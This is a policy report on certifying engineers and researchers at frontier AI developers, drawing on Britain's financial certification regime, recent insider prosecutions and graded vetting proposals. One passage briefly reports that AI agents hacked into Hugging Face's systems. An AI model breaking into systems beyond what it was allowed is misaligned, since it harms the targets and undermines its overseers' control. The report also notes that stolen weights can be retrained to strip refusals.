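# Internal certification of safety-relevant staff at AI developers and its conflicts of interest

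## What staff certification is and why it is proposed for AI developers

Staff certification is a formal, recorded and time-limited decision that a named person is fit to hold a particular role. In Britain, banks and other financial firms assess and certify many of their own employees under a regulator's rules. The proposal for AI would have frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, do the same for engineers and researchers with access to those models or the machines that produce them.

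At an AI company, a certificate would be a short document naming one engineer and one job, such as maintaining the software that runs training. It would cite the written standard used to assess her, carry the signature of the manager accountable for the assessment, and expire on a set date, perhaps after a year. The job would be a certified role, meaning one that nobody may do without a current certificate. Her access would therefore stop if the certificate expired, just as if it had been refused; without that consequence, the company would only be keeping records.

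Certificates that expire create recurring work for managers. Suppose a hypothetical company, the example developer, has 3,000 staff and contractors, 400 of them in certified roles. If certificates last a year, its managers must make 400 decisions a year, or about eight a week, and each decision needs evidence behind it. Much of the argument about certification is over whether managers would actually assess each person or just sign off a list of names.

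### Background checks, clearances, licences and model assessments

Certification resembles several existing instruments, including vetting, which is the collection and checking of facts about a person before and during access. The background check that most employers run on new recruits is one form of vetting. Vetting provides evidence for the decision to certify someone, but it isn't sufficient for that decision. For example, a manager may refuse to certify an engineer whose criminal record check is clean because the engineer has never learned the procedure for reporting a failed safety test.

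A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may have access to classified information. It does not show whether that person can run a training job safely. It also doesn't suit commercial models very well, since they are not ordinarily classified.

A professional licence is permission to practise granted by a body outside the employer, and the holder keeps it when changing jobs, as a doctor does when leaving a hospital. Under firm-run certification, the employer decides whether to certify someone, while a regulator sets the rules and may inspect. The certificate ends with the role, so the next employer has to assess the person afresh. This difference matters somewhat in the AI industry, where employees frequently move between companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, and lawsuits have followed over files they allegedly took with them.

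Assessments of AI models have a different purpose again. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, whose first work will cover the alignment of models and the safeguards around them during training and internal use. The blogger thezvi describes the terms Apollo announced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's assessors may talk to OpenAI's researchers, but they may publish what they learn this way only if OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. So even an assessment of a model depends partly on what employees are willing to say and what their employer is willing to confirm. The assessors also receive access to source code and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model from partway through training), so a certification scheme might have to cover them too.

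### What one person with access can do

The case for singling out these jobs is that one person in them can do serious harm. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model, though they need suitable hardware to run it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copy. The developer's protections around its own service, such as request filters, usage records and the power to close accounts, don't apply to the copy. The copy does keep the refusals that training built into the model, but someone who holds the weights can try to remove those refusals with further training. At the example developer, 40 of the 400 people in certified roles can move model weights.

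Access to an unreleased model is narrower, since an employee may be able to use the model but not copy it. Staff work with models before the developer has finished testing them, and testers sometimes need a version without safeguards to find out what the model can do. An employee with such a version can use abilities that the public will get later in restricted form, or never, and can also tell outsiders what is coming.

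Training infrastructure means the data centres, the chips, and the software that runs one job across thousands of chips. Someone with the right permissions can alter the data a model learns from, or the code that scores its answers during training, and so change how the model behaves for everyone who later uses it. The same person might also switch off the logs that would have recorded the change. A careless edit to the same data or code can do comparable damage.

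Information about the work is valuable too, even to someone who never gets access to the weights. "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information," Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital, as Mint reported. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies ideas from the security management of human staff to AI systems, observes that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. A certificate that accurately describes someone's access when it is issued may therefore be inaccurate within months.

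### Loyalty and conduct

A certificate could cover a person's loyalty or their conduct. Loyalty means that the person will not steal, leak or sabotage. Conduct means that the person is competent, follows safety procedures and reports problems honestly. Someone can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, an engineer who would never sell a secret may still skip a required test to meet a launch date, and an engineer with good reviews for careful work may be secretly copying files.

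Martin and Mercer use a model of trustworthiness with four dimensions: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Benign intentions correspond closely to loyalty, while competence and consistency belong to conduct. Integrity, which they describe as generally behaving towards others according to acceptable ethical standards, involves both, since people can lie to steal or to hide a botched experiment. Their account of insiders also includes people who do harm unwittingly, and some of OpenAI's staff training, as the Journal describes it, addresses this risk. The company tells employees to wipe their whiteboards in case somebody has compromised the cleaning staff, since even a loyal engineer who forgets could expose a diagram to a spy.

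Certifying loyalty and certifying conduct require different evidence. Disloyalty is hidden and presumably rare, so an assessor mostly has to predict it from indirect signs, such as undisclosed outside work or odd patterns of access. Conduct can be assessed from ordinary work records, such as test records, code reviews, and incident reports, including how long staff took to file them. There are also some harms that a loyalty check could not prevent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a technology startup. Screening employees for foreign contacts would not help prevent such an event, but engineers might prevent one by carefully confining and monitoring the agents.

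Martin and Mercer write that many established processes and customs in personnel security have only a limited empirical basis, and they call the field immature compared with cyber security. Certification would rely on those same processes for evidence about loyalty, and would not make them more reliable.

### The Google and OpenAI cases

Two American prosecutions have made the trustworthiness of AI staff a public issue. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. While working at Google, he also secretly became affiliated with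 two technology companies in China, one of them his own. The stolen material described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The department's account does not mention model weights.

In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret counts stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has also imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned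 over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Ding joined Google in May 2019, and prosecutors placed the first thefts three years later, so a background check at hiring would probably have found nothing. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turn against their employer after they join, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Infiltration may be undercounted, since a planted spy may be harder to catch than a colleague who turns later. The best argument for putting an expiry date on certification is this pattern of staff turning after they are hired.

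An annual certificate would not necessarily have stopped him, because its value depends on the vetting behind each renewal. If Google had renewed one every May, the 2022 renewal would have come at about the time the copying began. The 2023 renewal would have come just after the uploads ended, about seven months before he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned. By then he was already acting as chief executive of his own company, but a question about outside work would have exposed him only if he had answered truthfully or somebody had checked. Prosecutors said that he had disclosed neither company to Google. They also said, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts, that while he was in China an intern used his identification card to make it look as though he was at the office.

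The OpenAI case is due to go to trial on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026, and the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. On 24 November a magistrate judge ordered his release on a bond of one million dollars, finding that prosecutors had not produced enough evidence to justify holding him until trial, according to EFE's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke the release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia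 gave him a reason to leave the country, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gave the hearing date as 3 December.

This case is weaker evidence for certifying people with access to models than the headlines suggest. OpenAI said it had no indication that the man had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The charge concerns conversations in a building, so a scheme that required certificates only for model access might not have covered the alleged act. Two prosecutions also do not establish how common such cases are. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but the article gives no count to support this.

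Both cases show a gap between what must be proved in court and what an employer may act on. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes Ding's lawyer telling the jury that "you can be a bad employee" and adding, "That is not a crime." She was right about the law. OpenAI dismissed its engineer in October without waiting for a verdict. Certification would let a company withdraw access on grounds well short of a crime, with a written standard and a record of the reasons. But a person could lose a career on evidence that no court has tested.

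### The conflict of interest, and the law

An employer that certified its own staff would be judging people whose work it needs, using evidence it holds, and would bear only part of the harm if it judged wrongly. Its interest in staff loyalty is fairly close to the public's, because a stolen model is the company's own loss. AI firms are already hiring counter-intelligence staff, mostly at salaries from $200,000 to around $500,000, according to The Straits Times. But the company's loss may be much smaller than the harm to other people if a dangerous model is stolen. The company's interest in staff conduct can conflict with the public's, because an engineer who honestly reports a failed safety test may delay a product her employer wants to sell, while a colleague who keeps quiet loses it no money that quarter. An internal certifier may also lack the authority to refuse certification. The recruiter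 Kathy Lavinder said of executives and their private lives that "security teams don't have a veto," and a certifier who wanted to reject a company's leading scientist could face the same difficulty.

Whether any law already requires AI developers to certify such staff is less clear than the public debate implies. Kremer, an advocate, told Fox News Digital that the technology sector has significantly fewer federal safeguards than other industries, but this does not establish that no federal, state or foreign statute requires certification. The mood in Washington has not favoured new duties. Mint reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation before the United Nations, and Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have made AI companies install a kill switch for rogue systems, though that bill did not concern the staff who run them. A developer could certify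 its staff without a statute, but it would be writing its own standard, and no regulator would have the right to inspect the files.

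## How British financial firms certify their own staff

British banks have certified their own staff since 2016, and most other British financial firms later began doing the same. Britain is preparing to abolish the system, so much of the evidence about how it has worked comes from people arguing over whether to keep it.

### From approved persons to certified staff

Under the older system, the approved persons regime, the regulator itself decided who could hold a listed job. The bank applied, the regulator looked into the candidate, and the approval lasted as long as the person stayed in the post. The 2008 financial crisis damaged confidence in this arrangement, as did the 2012 scandal over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that traders at several banks had been rigging. Parliament responded by setting up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, with members from both Houses.

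In its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the Commission concluded that approval had mostly controlled who could take a job and had done little to hold people responsible once they were in it. Senior bankers could deny knowledge of failures beneath them because responsibilities were often unclear. Many less senior staff whose conduct could do serious damage, including some traders, needed no approval. The Commission wanted a tougher regime for senior bankers and enforceable standards for a much wider group below them.

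Parliament legislated the same year, adding two sections on the certification of employees, 63E and 63F, to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. They became part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016. Banks had another year to issue their certificates. According to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), the regime was extended to most other authorised firms in 2021. Duties this detailed would normally be in a regulator's rulebook. Parliament put them in statute because confidence in the regulators was low after the crisis, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026).

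Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial safety of banks, insurers and some large investment firms, and those firms answer to both regulators.

The most senior people in a firm, such as the chief executive and the heads of finance and risk, need a regulator's approval before they start. The regulator has up to three months to decide, and the FCA (2026) reported that it decided 94.7% of recent applications within two months. The firm itself certifies less senior staff whose jobs could still allow them to do significant harm. HM Treasury counted about 139,000 certified staff in June 2025, holding roughly 262,000 certified functions between them, according to Mondaq's *FAQs On Proposed Reforms To The UK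 Senior Managers And Certification Regime*.

The main practical argument for letting the firm decide is the number of people involved. A regulator would have to reassess 139,000 people every year without ever seeing their work, while their managers see it every day. The arrangement's weakness is that these managers may depend on the revenue their staff bring in.

### One trader's year

Suppose a London bank hires a trader to buy and sell government bonds. She needs a certificate if one of the regulators has specified her kind of job in its rules. A regulator may specify a job only if it is satisfied that the job is a "significant-harm function". Section 63E of *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* defines this as a job that involves her in an aspect of the bank's regulated business that poses, or might pose, a risk of significant harm to the bank or any of its customers.

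A trader who can lose large sums of the bank's money easily meets this test. The PRA's *Certification* rules class her as a significant risk taker, a category that includes any employee whose work has a material impact on the bank's risk profile. The test does not cover harm to anyone other than the bank and its customers, which matters to those who want to apply it to AI.

Hiring her as a contractor would not necessarily take her outside the regime, because section 63E treats someone as an employee if she provides her services personally and the bank supervises, directs or controls how she does so. The bank need only take reasonable care that nobody does a specified job without a valid certificate, so one uncertified trader on the desk does not automatically put it in breach.

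The FCA's *SYSC 27.2 Requirements of the certification regime*, a chapter of its handbook that closely follows section 63F, sets out what evidence the bank must gather before she starts. The bank must consider her qualifications, training, competence and personal characteristics. It must also collect regulatory references from her previous financial employers, and the rules prescribe what these contain. If she is on secondment from a contractor, the bank may use the contractor's opinion of her, but the FCA tells it to consider how well the contractor knows the rules and how far it can trust the contractor's judgement.

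The bank then judges whether she is fit and proper, which is the regulators' test of a person's honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. The test includes financial soundness because someone with serious money troubles may be easier to tempt. There is no pass mark, but the bank may issue a certificate only if it is satisfied that she is fit and proper for this particular job. She might therefore pass as a bond trader but fail as the manager of a trading desk.

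Under section 63F, a certificate need only state that the bank is satisfied the employee is fit and proper to perform the function, and set out the aspects of the bank's affairs in which she will be involved. It lasts twelve months from the day of issue. The FCA reads the Act as allowing a shorter period but not a longer one. It reasons that forcing a bank to keep a certificate in force for longer than the bank thinks best would make it harder to ensure that staff are fit. A bank with doubts about a new trader could therefore certify her for three months and then reassess her.

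The bank may describe her functions broadly in the certificate, without listing every activity, and may include functions she does not yet perform if it has assessed her for them. Suppose that in September she moves from trading bonds herself to running software that trades them automatically. If the new work has different requirements for competence, knowledge, experience, training or character, the FCA expects the bank to assess her before she starts it rather than waiting until March. If the requirements are the same and the certificate is broad enough to cover the new work, she can continue under it. Broad drafting saves paperwork, but it also leaves the bank to decide whether a change is large enough to need a new assessment.

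Throughout the year she must follow the conduct rules, basic standards of behaviour for almost all staff at a financial firm. For example, she must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, and be open with the regulators. The Act has required firms to train their staff in these rules and to notify the regulator when they discipline someone for a breach. If her manager finds in November that she has entered a false price to hide a loss, and the bank gives her a formal warning, the bank must report it. A careful bank would also ask straight away whether she is still fit and proper, even though her certificate has four months to run.

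The certificate expires in March, and the bank must decide again whether to certify her. If it refuses, it must tell her in writing what it proposes to do, such as move or dismiss her, and why. The FCA also tells the bank to consider whether the facts behind the refusal amount to a breach of the conduct rules that it should report. The two sections of the Act give her no right of appeal to the regulator or a tribunal, so she would have to rely on her rights as an employee.

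### Who answers for the process, and what the regulator sees

Neither section names the person inside the bank who must make the decision. Firms told HM Treasury that line managers, compliance officers and human resources staff spend time on the yearly exercise. At most firms, however, the regulators' rules require one senior manager to take overall responsibility for the firm's certification duties. This is one of the "prescribed responsibilities", each of which must be assigned to a named senior manager. If the firm breaches its certification duties and that manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulator can act against her personally.

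This executive can therefore be held accountable without proof that she knew about a bad certificate, as long as certification was her responsibility, the firm broke the rules, and she had not done what someone in her position reasonably could. This gives her a motive to build a process that will look respectable to an investigator. It is less clear whether that produces better judgements about traders or only more paperwork.

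The FCA sees far less than the bank does. The bank must send it the trader's details, including every certified function she holds, for the Directory, a public list of certified and senior staff. The bank also reports disciplinary action under the conduct rules. The assessments stay at the bank, which must keep a record of every employee with a valid certificate and can expect supervisors to ask for its papers. The Directory alone does not show the FCA how thoroughly the trader's manager assessed her.

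Even the information regulators do receive may be of limited use. Firms complained to HM Treasury that the duty to report breaches covered trivial cases, and some were unsure what the regulators did with the reports.

### The 2026 reforms

The reforms grew out of a review that the previous government announced in December 2022. HM Treasury called for evidence on the regime in March 2023, according to the FCA. In July 2025 the current government published a growth strategy for financial services, which included an aim, shared by both regulators, to halve the burden of the regime. On the same day, the government opened a consultation on removing certification from the Act.

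The first changes came on 22 April 2026, in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) and the PRA's *PS12/26*, under powers the regulators already had. Most took effect two days later. Firms no longer had to certify one person for several overlapping functions, which the FCA expected to cut the number of certified roles by about 15%. The changes also gave firms more time to update the Directory and simplified the annual checks, though a bank still had to reassess each of its certified staff every year. CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026) describes the final rules as largely the ones the regulators had consulted on.

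HM Treasury announced on the same day that it would remove certification from the Act altogether, including the annual renewal. The plan at that stage was more a transfer of power than an abolition, because the regulators would be free to write a "more proportionate, flexible and risk-sensitive approach" into their own rulebooks. The government would time the repeal to avoid leaving gaps.

Six months later, on 22 October, the regulators proposed not to write a replacement. Under the plans, as National Law Review summarises them, FCA-regulated firms would no longer have to identify certified roles, assess and certify the people in them, or obtain regulatory references for them. The FCA would rely instead on the conduct rules and on existing rules that require firms to employ competent staff. The PRA would still require banks, building societies and insurers to take reasonable steps to ensure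 that only people of good repute and integrity do the jobs that now need a certificate. According to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026), the FCA would also close the Directory because it considers its new Firm Checker more useful to consumers.

Firms would still check honesty and competence when they appoint someone, and again whenever they had reason to. Reassessing people only on suspicion takes much less work than reassessing everyone on a fixed schedule, because most people in most years give no reason for suspicion. But someone has to notice the reason first. Google apparently did not suspect Linwei Ding while he was copying its files, so a rule of this kind would not have led it to review him.

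The conduct rules would stay, but the duties around them would be lighter. Firms would have to tell staff which rules apply and the consequences of a breach, but would no longer have a statutory duty to train them. For most staff below senior manager level, firms would have to report a breach to the FCA only if they dismissed the person or gave a final written warning, and they would have 14 months to do so. The PRA would go further for people in formerly certified roles, requiring firms to report a suspension, dismissal or pay cut within seven business days. The FCA suggests renaming the remaining regime the "Senior Managers and Conduct Rules regime", according to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026).

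For more senior posts, the regulators would rely on firms' judgement more than they do now. At banks and other large firms, several of these posts would no longer need the regulator's approval, and the firm would vet the candidate and then notify the regulator. One such post is the head of internal audit, who looks for weaknesses in the firm's own controls. When HM Treasury consulted on this idea, a minority of respondents warned that internal pressure, for instance from a group's headquarters, could lead to unsuitable appointments, and that the regulator's objectivity would be lost. The regulators could still require approval if they had serious concerns about a firm's governance. They would also keep approval for the chief operations role because of the operational risks from AI and cyber incidents, and would review that decision after two years.

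The FCA accepts that the proposal could leave regulators with less information and fewer means of prevention, as EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports. It has also asked whether it should keep certification for a smaller set of jobs, and some of the requirements on references, according to Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026). Travers Smith thinks the FCA is unlikely to change course.

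None of this is law yet. The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which would repeal the two sections, entered the House of Lords on 19 May 2026. It had completed six days in committee by the summer recess, with the next stage due in the autumn, according to Mondaq's *The New Financial Services And Markets Bill*. It had not received Royal Assent by 23 November, when Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) appeared. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The regulators aim to publish final rules by the end of June and bring them into force about six months later, and firms must keep certifying their staff until then.

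### The savings, and what the respondents said

Cost is the best-documented argument for abolition. The FCA estimates that firms spend £434.5 million a year complying with the whole regime and that its October proposals would cut this by about 53%. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) attributes £133 million of the saving to ending certification, the largest single item with a figure attached. Spread over 139,000 people, that is roughly £960 each per year.

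At the same rate, the example developer would pay about £380,000 a year to certify its 400 people. The real figure could well be higher, since a serious assessment of someone who can copy model weights should take longer than a routine one in a bank. The expense concerns banks with thousands of certified staff, but it would be small for a company that trains frontier models. The objection that a certificate achieves nothing would apply to developers more readily than the objection about cost, because it does not depend on the size of the company.

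The same objection recurs in the replies to HM Treasury's consultation. The Treasury received 58 replies, and a "significant majority" favoured taking certification out of the Act. Firms with many certified staff said they carried out thousands of individual assessments a year with no clear added value. Several respondents said the certificate had become a formality that offered little assurance beyond what firms already documented internally. The Treasury does not say how many respondents held each view.

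These complaints could describe two different situations. A certificate may be a formality because the firm already assesses its staff well through appraisals, supervision and compliance checks, and the certificate only repeats the result. In that case, abolishing it loses nothing. But it may also be a formality because managers sign without checking, and abolishing it would then remove an occasion on which a better-run system might have made them assess their staff properly.

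The respondents mostly had the first situation in mind. They argued that without the certificate, firms would still have a duty to employ fit and proper staff, and senior managers would still be accountable. This is reasonable for a British bank, which has supervisors and a long rulebook. The argument is weaker for an AI developer that has neither, because a certificate might be the only written judgement on whether an engineer should have the access she has.

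A small minority opposed removing the statutory duty. They thought that certification reinforced individual accountability below the senior managers, and that without the duty standards could become less consistent, particularly at smaller firms. Some feared that firms would reduce their oversight of staff who deal with customers, or would conclude from the repeal that fitness mattered less. The opponents generally offered no detailed alternative and wanted firms to carry out the existing duty better. Other respondents suggested reviewing people less often or requiring certification for fewer jobs. Most supporters of reform thought these changes were too small to reduce the burden much.

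The respondents were also far from neutral. HM Treasury names 54 of the organisations that replied, and most are financial firms or their trade associations. Only one, the Financial Services Consumer Panel, exists to represent consumers, although a few professional bodies and some members of the public also replied. Firms pay for every assessment, but if certification prevents a fraud, much of the benefit goes to customers and other firms. A firm could therefore find certification a waste of its own money even if the public got good value from it.

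The firms may still be right. They run the process and know better than anyone else what a line manager does with the form. Some singled out the conduct rules as important and not burdensome, which suggests they could tell a useful duty from a useless one. Their complaint about certificates therefore deserves more weight than it would if they had objected to every part of the regime. But it is much weaker evidence about harm to other people than about cost and paperwork, which the firms know well.

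Earlier assessments of the regime were more favourable. When the regulators sought views in 2023, respondents generally agreed that it was meeting its objectives, according to the FCA's consultation paper of July 2025. The PRA's *CP18/25*, published alongside that paper, describes the regime as widely regarded as having improved the safety and soundness of British financial firms. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, most of the firms surveyed thought that the regime had improved behaviour. These sources also had interests, since firms have some reason to give their supervisor favourable answers and regulators have some reason to think well of rules they administer.

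These verdicts also concern the regime as a whole. A chief executive who can lose her career over a failure she should have prevented may well behave differently, and a survey would then show an improvement that had nothing to do with the trader's certificate. The praise of 2020 and 2023 is therefore compatible with the complaints of 2025, because the senior managers' part of the regime may have worked well while certifying more junior staff achieved little.

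If banks refused certificates to a few hundred people a year for good reasons, that would show the process is more than a formality. HM Treasury's response gives no figure for refusals, and the FCA's procedure requires a firm to consider whether the conduct behind a refusal needs reporting, but not to report every refusal. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because a bank that discovers serious misconduct will usually dismiss the person at once, and someone who expects to fail may resign before the renewal date. A low refusal rate could therefore mean either that managers are careless or that unfit people leave before they can be refused.

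The most useful evidence would compare misconduct, for example between people in certified jobs and people in similar jobs just outside the definition, or at the same firms before and after 2016. HM Treasury's response contains neither comparison. It reports opinions about whether annual certification is worth the effort, and the government based its decision largely on those opinions and on the cost.

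### Ireland and Australia

Other countries have copied parts of the British regime, as the PRA points out. Ireland's Individual Accountability Framework Act of 2023 requires financial firms to certify at least once a year that each person in a "controlled function" meets the Central Bank of Ireland's standards of fitness and probity. Each person must also agree to comply with those standards. The requirement includes senior people whom the central bank has already approved, so their employers must reassess them every year. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025, covers only directors and senior executives. Firms judge their suitability and register them with the regulators, and must hold back part of their variable pay for several years so that they can cut it if an executive fails in her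 duties. Staff below them are not certified. A trader's fitness is a matter for her managers, whose own pay is at risk if they run their part of the business badly. At the example developer, the Australian model would cover a few executives and none of the 40 engineers who can move the model weights.

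## Choosing which AI roles need a certificate

A developer that wanted to certify its staff would first have to decide which jobs to include. It could choose them by job title, by the holder's access to company systems, or by the harm the holder could do. The company has an interest in including fewer jobs, because each one takes up managers' time and could require someone to tell a valued engineer to stop work.

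### Title, access or harm

Job titles are the easiest basis for deciding who needs a certificate, but they describe AI work badly. The personnel department already has them, and a regulator could publish a list that every firm would read in much the same way. However, one research engineer may run training jobs on the newest model while another draws charts from public data. A rule that named the title would cover both, and the company could exempt either one by changing her title.

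A rule based on access starts from the permissions on the company's computers: who can copy the weights, change the training code or use an unreleased model. Software can print that list every morning. It will include people no manager would have thought of, such as someone who left the training team last year and kept his permissions. (He should simply lose them, which is cheaper than certifying him.)

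A rule based on access permissions misses people who hold sensitive knowledge. A RAND report on protecting the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress notes that a company can keep model weights in one place, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, communications and human expertise. An engineer who gives up every permission still knows how the model works. The rule also misses people whose power lies in making decisions. A vice-president may need only email to declare that a model has passed its safety tests.

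A rule based on harm can include both of them, since it covers any damage someone in the job could do through malice or carelessness. Applying the rule also requires judgement, and under firm-run certification the employer would do much of the judging. A company may sincerely believe that its head of testing could not cause a disaster because colleagues would catch her mistakes, while those colleagues are relying on her to catch theirs.

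The best approach is probably to define the scope by harm, then turn that definition into a list of permissions and a list of decisions, which leave less to judgement. Anyone who holds a listed permission or may take a listed decision would need a certificate, whatever their job title. The British regime works roughly this way. The statute contains the harm test, and the FCA's *The Certification Regime* lists eight functions, including algorithmic trading and managing other certified employees.

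### The British harm test applied to AI

The British test would need rewriting for AI because it counts only harm to the firm or its customers. A job that allows someone to steal model weights meets the test because the firm could lose its main asset, and so does a job that allows someone to sabotage a model that paying customers use. But if a tester runs only half of the required checks and wrongly reports that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from the firm.

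The existing words may already cover her job for some disasters, since a disaster on that scale could ruin the company too. But relying on them makes the scope of a public-safety rule depend on whether the disaster also harms the firm, and often it might not. For example, investigators may never trace an attack to a particular model. Jobs would then fall outside the regime in the cases where the company's own interest gives the public least protection.

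The simplest amendment is to add harm to the public. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* provides a small precedent. For firms that manage compensation claims, it widens the meaning of "customer" to include people who have or may have a claim the firm is handling. Some people in the industry already describe the test more broadly than Parliament wrote it. Worksmart's *The Certification Regime* (2020), a briefing for members of the Investment Association, refers to staff who could have a significant impact on customers, the firm or markets.

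The certification duty in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* also applies only to functions connected with a "regulated activity", and training an AI model is not one. An AI version of the duty would have to name its own activities, presumably training, testing, storage, internal use and release. Internal use should be included because a model can do damage before it has any customers.

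Once the test counts risks to the public, it could cover almost everyone at a frontier developer, since nearly any job there might pose some risk to someone. British law avoids this by having regulators specify the jobs, but without a regulator, the developer would specify them itself.

### Two proposals that grade roles by access

Two proposals from 2026 grade roles instead of drawing a single line between certified and uncertified staff. The more detailed one comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that drew on security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a standard of protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes that a developer assign one of five sensitivity levels to every position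 in the company.

Level 1 is ordinary corporate access, and level 5 is for custodians of model weights. A separate framework document defines the levels in detail, but the agreements staff must sign show roughly how they differ. Staff at levels 1 and 2 sign a standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. Level 3 staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Level 4 staff must also give notice of travel and acknowledge that some actions need two people's approval. Level 5 staff also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Vetting is more thorough at higher levels.

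The level belongs to the position, and the company must review it every year and whenever the duties or access change significantly. This is sensible because insiders tend to collect more access than their role gives them. The review works only if the reviewer looks at actual permissions, because access can grow for years while the job description stays the same.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a coarser, three-step scale. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test models for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber abilities, would have their foreign contacts reviewed more closely. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would be vetted most rigorously. The article appeared after the US Commerce Department had briefly required a licence for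 any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models. It argues that graded vetting is better than excluding foreign staff. A certification scheme would have to cover citizens too, since they can also be careless or corrupt.

A three-step scale is easier to apply consistently than a five-step one, where staff could spend a lot of time disputing whether a job is at level 3 or level 4. But the middle step of the Just Security scale might include much of a company's research staff if most of them use unreleased models daily. Access is becoming the usual basis for such schemes. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, also call for vetting staff in a way adapted to their access to sensitive AI capabilities.

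### People who approve tests and releases

Both scales are designed mainly to detect disloyalty, and neither singles out the people who approve safety tests or releases. An engineer who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon is on the middle step of the Just Security scale because the test might show her export-controlled information. The closer review at that step would cover her travel and foreign contacts but reveal little about whether she would report a failed result two days before a launch. Her director, who reads a two-page summary and approves the release, might never work with the model directly and could remain on the lowest step.

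The SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, has a similar gap. It builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. The catalogue's notes describe how the federal government grades a post by the damage that misconduct in it could do, whereas the draft's own guidance grades a post by its access to the most sensitive models and to critical infrastructure. That is reasonable in a standard meant to protect against foreign spies. But a developer that used the draft's levels as its whole certification scheme could thoroughly assess the staff who have custody of its model weights and overlook the people who decide whether a model is safe to release.

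*The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes "public trust" positions in the US government. These require no access to classified information, but poor judgement or misconduct in them could harm government operations or public confidence. Agencies decide eligibility for them separately from security clearances. A developer could likewise give each role two grades, one for what the holder could steal or sabotage and one for the harm the holder's bad judgement could cause. The director who approves releases might get a low grade for the first and a very high grade for the second.

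Requiring certificates for safety testers carries a risk for the public, because a company can remove a tester who reports too many failures by refusing to certify them. But exempting testers would not prevent this, since the company can already move or dismiss them. If it refused a certificate, it would at least have to record its reasons.

### Executives, outsiders and supervisors of AI agents

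Executives are hard to cover by looking at permissions, because they can direct people who hold permissions without holding any themselves. If a chief executive can order an engineer to skip a test, or waive the rule that two people must approve a transfer of weights, the power to overrule a control should be on the list of decisions that require a certificate. In Britain, a regulator approves the most senior people at financial firms. An AI developer without a regulator would have to give this task to its board, because a certificate that a subordinate signs for the chief executive provides little assurance.

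When a committee decides on a release, it can be unclear who is responsible. The FCA treats a committee member as a manager if she has authority, together with others, to commit the firm. It also counts internal departments such as information technology and legal. Under the same rule, everyone with a vote on an AI release committee would need a certificate. But the FCA's *SYSC 27 Senior managers and certification regime* excludes non-executive directors. A developer that gave its outside directors the final say over dangerous releases would have good reason to include them.

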